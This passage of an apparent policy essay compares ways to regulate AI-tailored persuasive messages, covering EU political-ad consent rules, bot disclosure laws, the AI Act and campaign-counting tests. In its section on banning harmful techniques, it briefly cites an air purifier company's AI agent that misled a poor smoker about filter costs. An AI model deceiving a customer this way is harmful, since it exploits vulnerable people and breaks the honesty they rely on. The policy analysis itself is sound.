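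The sameness test may not cover the candidate's letters, although they reach far more people than the other messages. The adviser is doing ordinary work for people who hired him. The volunteer is a harder case, because 600 similar letters from a political committee would be a mass mailing under US election law. But she is one unpaid person giving her own opinion, much as Margaret McIntyre did with her leaflets. A good rule would probably cover the candidate but not the adviser or the volunteer.

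### Consent to the use of personal data

The main example of a rule based on personal data is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which has applied in full since 10 October 2025. It covers messages from parties and candidates, and messages from anyone else who is trying to influence a vote or the making of a law. A sender may use personal data to target online political advertising only under three conditions:

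- the sender collected the data from the person concerned
- that person explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising, separately from any other consent
- the sender doesn't profile people using sensitive data, such as their political opinions, religion or health

If the candidate emailed her 40,000 messages to voters in the EU, she would break the first two conditions, because her model gathered its facts from the web. She would break them even though the voters had published those facts themselves. She might also break the third condition. Under the regulation, a guess about someone's politics counts as sensitive even if it is wrong, so if her model guessed from a voter's job that he was a socialist, she could not use that guess even with his consent.

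The regulation defines targeting techniques as ways of addressing an advertisement "only to a specific person or group of persons" on the basis of personal data. Tailoring will usually count as targeting under this definition, even if the candidate writes to everyone in the district, because an email written for one voter goes only to her. An exemption for newsletters supports this reading. Parties and nonprofits may write to their members and subscribers without the separate consent, provided that they don't use personal data to select "the recipients and the messages they receive". A party that had a language model rewrite its newsletter for each subscriber would probably lose the exemption.

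It is less clear how the rule applies to a chatbot. A voter who tells a chatbot she is worried about her rent has supplied the data herself, but she hasn't explicitly agreed to its use in political advertising. If she adds that she votes Green, she has revealed a political opinion, and the chatbot may not be allowed to adapt its arguments to it. In March 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2026), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, was still preparing guidelines on these rules. It asked people in the industry how they distinguished "permissible personalisation" from "prohibited profiling".

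### Printed letters and private messages

The regulation also imposes transparency duties on both print and online advertising. A publisher must label each political advertisement, name its sponsor and disclose whether the sender targeted it. A fuller notice must show how much the sponsor spent, including on the wider campaign where relevant. These duties arise only when somebody provides a political advertising service, normally for payment, so they don't apply to phone calls or electronic messages that involve no such service.

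The candidate's printed letters could fall outside both sets of duties. The European Commission's draft *Guidance to support the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2025) explained that the consent rule covers only online advertising. The transparency duties don't apply to a candidate's in-house work, and the regulation excludes printing and postal services as ancillary services. She could therefore probably post all 40,000 letters without a label or this kind of consent, although Europe's general data protection law would still limit how she used the voters' details.

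If she emailed the same messages herself, she would need consent but wouldn't have to label them. If she paid a marketing firm to write and send them, she would still need consent, and the firm would have to label them. None of these differences depends on how similar the messages are, so the regulation avoids the weakness of the sameness test. But it has a large gap for messages on paper, which Kloiber used to reach his voters.

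The volunteer could rely on an exemption for political opinions that people express in a personal capacity. Officials may consider whether she is writing on someone else's behalf, whether she is generally active in campaigning, and whether her message goes to an indefinite number of people. She is writing to a definite number, the six hundred neighbours in a directory, but her case would be weaker if the candidate's staff had given her the list and the wording.

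### Meta and Google leave the market

Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political advertisements in the EU before the regulation took full effect. It cited "significant new operational challenges and legal uncertainties" in a statement quoted in Cnam's *Présentation de l'équipe sur les publicités politiques en ligne* (2025). Meta stopped on 6 October 2025. It gave similar reasons in *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) and called the requirements "unworkable".

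Some paid political advertising continued anyway. According to SEE Check's *The Consequences of Meta’s Political Ad Ban*, researchers found that 14 parliamentary candidates from Hungary's governing party, Fidesz, placed 181 political advertisements on Facebook in January 2026. Meta classified and removed only 19 of them. The others avoided explicit party branding.

Who Targets Me's *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU’s political ad regulation* argues that the withdrawal helped the far right. Political actors in Germany spent about €14 million on online advertisements in the three months before the 2025 federal election. The far-right AfD accounted for 2.75% of political spending on the major platforms, while the Greens spent around ten times as much. When the advertisements disappeared, centrist parties lost a tool that the AfD had hardly used. Who Targets Me, which monitors online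 political advertising, thinks the platforms would probably have stayed if the EU had regulated only transparency, not targeting.

These figures measure which parties lost advertising, not how anyone voted. Field experiments generally find that election advertising changes few votes, so losing it probably changed few too. The far right also did not gain everywhere. Fidesz lost power in spring 2026, in what UTS (2026) describes as one of the first national elections after the withdrawal.

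The complaint about transparency is more convincing. Meta's public ad library would have recorded the posts a party bought, but a party that can no longer buy them may rely more on free posts, emails and printed letters. On 12 October 2026 the EU opened its own pilot repository for notices about online political advertisements, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU political ad repository targets transparency after regulation takes effect* (2026). Its use is voluntary for now, and the two companies that dominated the market have stopped selling the advertisements it is meant to record.

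The Commission met interested groups in November to review the regulation's first year. Other lawmakers could learn from that year that a consent rule can limit tailoring in theory and still make politics harder to observe, if the companies that kept the best public records decide that compliance isn't worth the trouble.

### Making bots identify themselves

Under a rule based on automation, it doesn't matter how much the sender knows about the reader. California's bot law, passed in 2018, makes it unlawful to use a bot online to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. The sender must also intend to deceive the person about the content of the message. A sender who discloses the bot isn't liable. New Jersey legislators have proposed a very similar bill.

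The California law defines a bot as an automated online account whose actions or posts are all, or substantially all, the work of something other than a person. That definition doesn't cover printed letters. It may not cover text messages either, because the law describes "online" in terms of public-facing websites and applications. An election campaign could also point out that a person wrote and sent the first text, as was usual with the 2026 texting services, and that the AI only answered replies.

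A 2025 North Dakota law requires some political material to carry the words "This content generated by artificial intelligence." The law is mainly aimed at AI that imitates people, so it is doubtful that it covers an ordinary letter. Utah is less strict with most businesses, which have to disclose that a customer is dealing with AI only if the customer clearly asks.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act is the broadest rule. Companies that supply AI systems meant to interact with people must design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The duty doesn't require proof that anyone meant to deceive. It has applied since 2 August 2026, although the EU postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems to December 2027, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026).

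Article 50 also requires suppliers to put a machine-readable mark on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. According to the law firm Sidley, under a provisional agreement reached in May 2026, suppliers of systems on the market before August had until 2 December to comply. The duty should therefore now apply to both old and new systems.

The candidate's letters fit these provisions badly. A voter who reads a letter isn't interacting with an AI system, and a digital mark is unlikely to survive printing. Article 50 separately requires a visible disclosure on AI-generated text, but only on text published to inform the public about matters of public interest, and mailing a letter to one voter may not count as publishing. The candidate could also avoid this disclosure by having someone review the letters and take editorial responsibility for them.

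The postponed rules may suit her case better. The AI Act classes a system as high-risk if its intended purpose is to influence how people vote and its output reaches voters directly. Kloiber's app would have fit that description if he had used it in Europe, but a general chatbot that a volunteer used for one message probably would not. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep automatic logs and allow for human oversight. This approach regulates the tool that writes the letters, so officials don't have to compare the letters. A candidate who used a general-purpose model with a page of instructions might argue that she had no high-risk system.

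### Whether a label changes minds

Labeling a message as AI-written seems to have little effect on how persuasive it is. Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, had 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about policies such as importing medicines and paying college athletes. Some participants were told that an AI had written the argument, some that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. Nearly 95% of those who saw a label believed it. The arguments moved support by almost ten points on average, and the labels made no significant difference to that shift.

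An older experiment on sales calls found the opposite. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) studied loan sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. A voice bot sold as well as experienced staff when it didn't identify itself as a bot, but purchases fell by about 80% when it did so at the start of the call. Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt with it and thought it understood less.

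The two results are compatible. Survey participants read the argument whatever the label says, but a customer who hears that a bot is calling can end the call early. People have also become much more used to AI since 2019, so the same announcement might reduce sales less today. On this evidence, a label on the candidate's letters would hardly change how well they worked, but a label at the start of a sales call could greatly reduce sales, which would give the seller a strong reason to hide it.

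More specific warnings may be more effective. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that warning people that ChatGPT was biased against their party reduced persuasion. A notice saying "this letter was paid for by your landlord's association" might therefore matter more to a tenant than one saying "AI wrote this". The usual AI label also becomes less informative as more people write with AI, because it would appear on the adviser's carefully checked emails as well as on letters that nobody read before they were sent.

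### Banning harmful techniques

Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation.

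Both bans can apply to a message that only one person receives, but they are weak because an authority has to prove so much. The air purifier company's agent arguably exploited the smoker's lack of money when it misled him about the cost of filters, but an extra $250 a year may not be significant harm. The Act's introductory text also allows common and legitimate advertising that complies with other laws. The candidate's letter flatters a voter by praising their translations before it describes a housing bill, but the voter can still make an informed decision.

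EU consumer law may soon cover more of these practices. On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the proposal would replace the directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and add nearly twenty fairly specific duties. Parliament and the member states' governments had not yet taken positions, so the proposal may change a lot before it becomes law.

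The EU proposal would ban "dark patterns", meaning designs that push people into decisions they might not otherwise make. *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (The Brussels Times, 2026) gives the example of false claims that a product has almost sold out, and reports that companies could be fined up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. Such a claim would be unlawful however the seller worded it and however many shoppers read it.

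The Commission's 2025 consultation on the Digital Fairness Act already covered tailoring, including advertising that exploits "personal problems, financial challenges or negative mental states", according to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission consults on Digital Fairness Act* (2025). A ban worded that way would fit the smoker's case better than the AI Act does, because the company couldn't escape it just by showing that he had lost a modest sum. It wouldn't cover election letters, because the Digital Fairness Act concerns what businesses tell consumers.

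Any ban on a technique gives a regulator grounds to act once it has found a bad message, but doesn't help it find one.

### Counting the whole campaign

Lawmakers could also count everyone who receives a message from the same sender for the same purpose. Some rules already work roughly like this, including the British test for an "organised marketing campaign" and Google's limit on email from a single domain. The EU's political advertising regulation defines a campaign as a series of linked advertisements with common preparation, sponsorship or funding. In its draft guidance, the European Commission gave the example of a consultancy that tailors health infographics to different ages but keeps the same message and visual theme. However, the definition requires a contract for political advertising, so it would not cover a candidate who did everything herself.

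American securities law has long dealt with a similar problem, that a company might divide one share offering into several smaller ones that each qualify for an exemption. In 1962 the SEC listed five factors for deciding whether to count such offerings together, including whether they belonged to a single financing plan, happened at about the same time and had the same general purpose. In 2020 it replaced the list with a general principle and several safe harbours. Under one of them, offerings more than 30 days apart usually count separately. This history suggests that officials can use purpose to decide what to count together, but that people affected by the rule eventually want a more definite one.

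In *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether sending a separate transmission to each viewer counts as a public performance under copyright law. Aereo let subscribers watch broadcast television over the internet. When a subscriber chose a programme, Aereo assigned her one of thousands of tiny antennas, made a copy for her alone and streamed it to her, even if others were watching the same programme. Copyright owners have the right to control public performances, and Aereo argued that each transmission was private because only one person could receive it.

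Six justices rejected this argument. They held that a company that sends the same images and sounds to many people performs the work publicly, "regardless of the number of discrete communications it makes". Congress had written that a performance could be public even if people received it in separate places and at different times. The majority also thought that Aereo closely resembled the cable companies Congress had meant to cover, and that the antennas made no difference a subscriber would notice.

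*Aereo* is useful against a sender who relies only on the method of delivery. A broker who sent the same letter to 5,000 clients could not sensibly claim that separate envelopes made it 5,000 private communications. But the analogy fails for the candidate, who relies on the content of her letters. Every Aereo subscriber who chose the match saw the same match, so the Court could treat all the transmissions as transmissions of a single work. The candidate's letters have no text in common and share only a page of instructions, which the voters never see.

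The laws are also worded differently. Copyright law expressly covers separate transmissions, while FINRA's rule doesn't provide for adding up different letters. For political mail, Congress chose the phrase "identical or substantially similar", and a court that used *Aereo* to count the candidate's letters together would be rewriting it. *Aereo* is therefore a better model for legislators, who could state that a campaign is one communication even if its messages reach people separately and in different words.

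A rule based on the whole campaign would still have to define which letters belong to the same campaign. Counting by sender is simplest, but a political group could divide 40,000 letters among 100 committees, each of which sent 400 and stayed below a threshold of 500. The law would have to count committees under common control as one sender. Counting by purpose avoids this problem but can be too broad, because the candidate's staff, her party and the volunteer all share the purpose of electing her.

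Shared instructions are firmer evidence, because a regulator can ask to see them and run them on invented voters. A sender might have one model write fresh instructions for every letter, but the regulator could then look at the instructions given to that model. The test would give an odd result if a tenants' group published a chatbot that helped 5,000 people write to their neighbours, because the letters would share instructions but come from 5,000 authors with their own reasons for writing. A more sensible rule would also require a common sender and use the instructions as evidence of who that was.

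### The four triggers compared

The table applies a simple version of each trigger to the three senders. The personal data rule covers anyone who uses personal data to choose recipients or tailor messages. The automation rule covers any message that AI has written. The harmful technique rule resembles the AI Act's ban. The campaign rule applies when one sender writes to more than 500 people for one purpose.

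| Trigger | Candidate's 40,000 letters | Adviser's 30 emails | Volunteer's 600 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Catches them | Wrongly catches them, since he has to use his clients' details | Wrongly catches them, since she used a directory |
| Automation | Catches them | Wrongly catches them, although he checked every one | Rightly leaves them alone |
| Harmful technique | Misses them unless they manipulate voters | Rightly leaves them alone | Rightly leaves them alone |
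| Whole campaign | Catches them | Rightly leaves them alone | Wrongly catches them |

Exemptions could correct several of these results. A personal data rule could allow a firm to use its clients' information to provide the service they pay for, and could exempt personal opinions, as the EU does. The rule would still not cover a persuasive chatbot that started with no information about anyone. In the United States, requiring candidates to get consent before writing to voters about politics would also face serious free speech objections.

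The automation rule would not apply to the adviser if it covered only messages that nobody had read before they were sent. But the candidate might then pay someone to open each letter for a second, much as texting platforms had employees press send. A rule could require a real review, but at a minute per letter this would take nearly 17 weeks of full-time work. Many candidates would rather accept the extra duties or send fewer letters.

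Raising the campaign threshold from 500 people to 5,000 would exclude the volunteer, but it would also exclude a town council candidate who had a model write to all 3,000 voters in the town and read none of the letters. A combined rule would avoid this by applying when one sender reaches more than 500 people with AI-written messages that nobody has reviewed. It would cover both candidates but not the adviser or the volunteer. It would not cover 40,000 copies of a letter that a candidate wrote herself, but the existing sameness test does.
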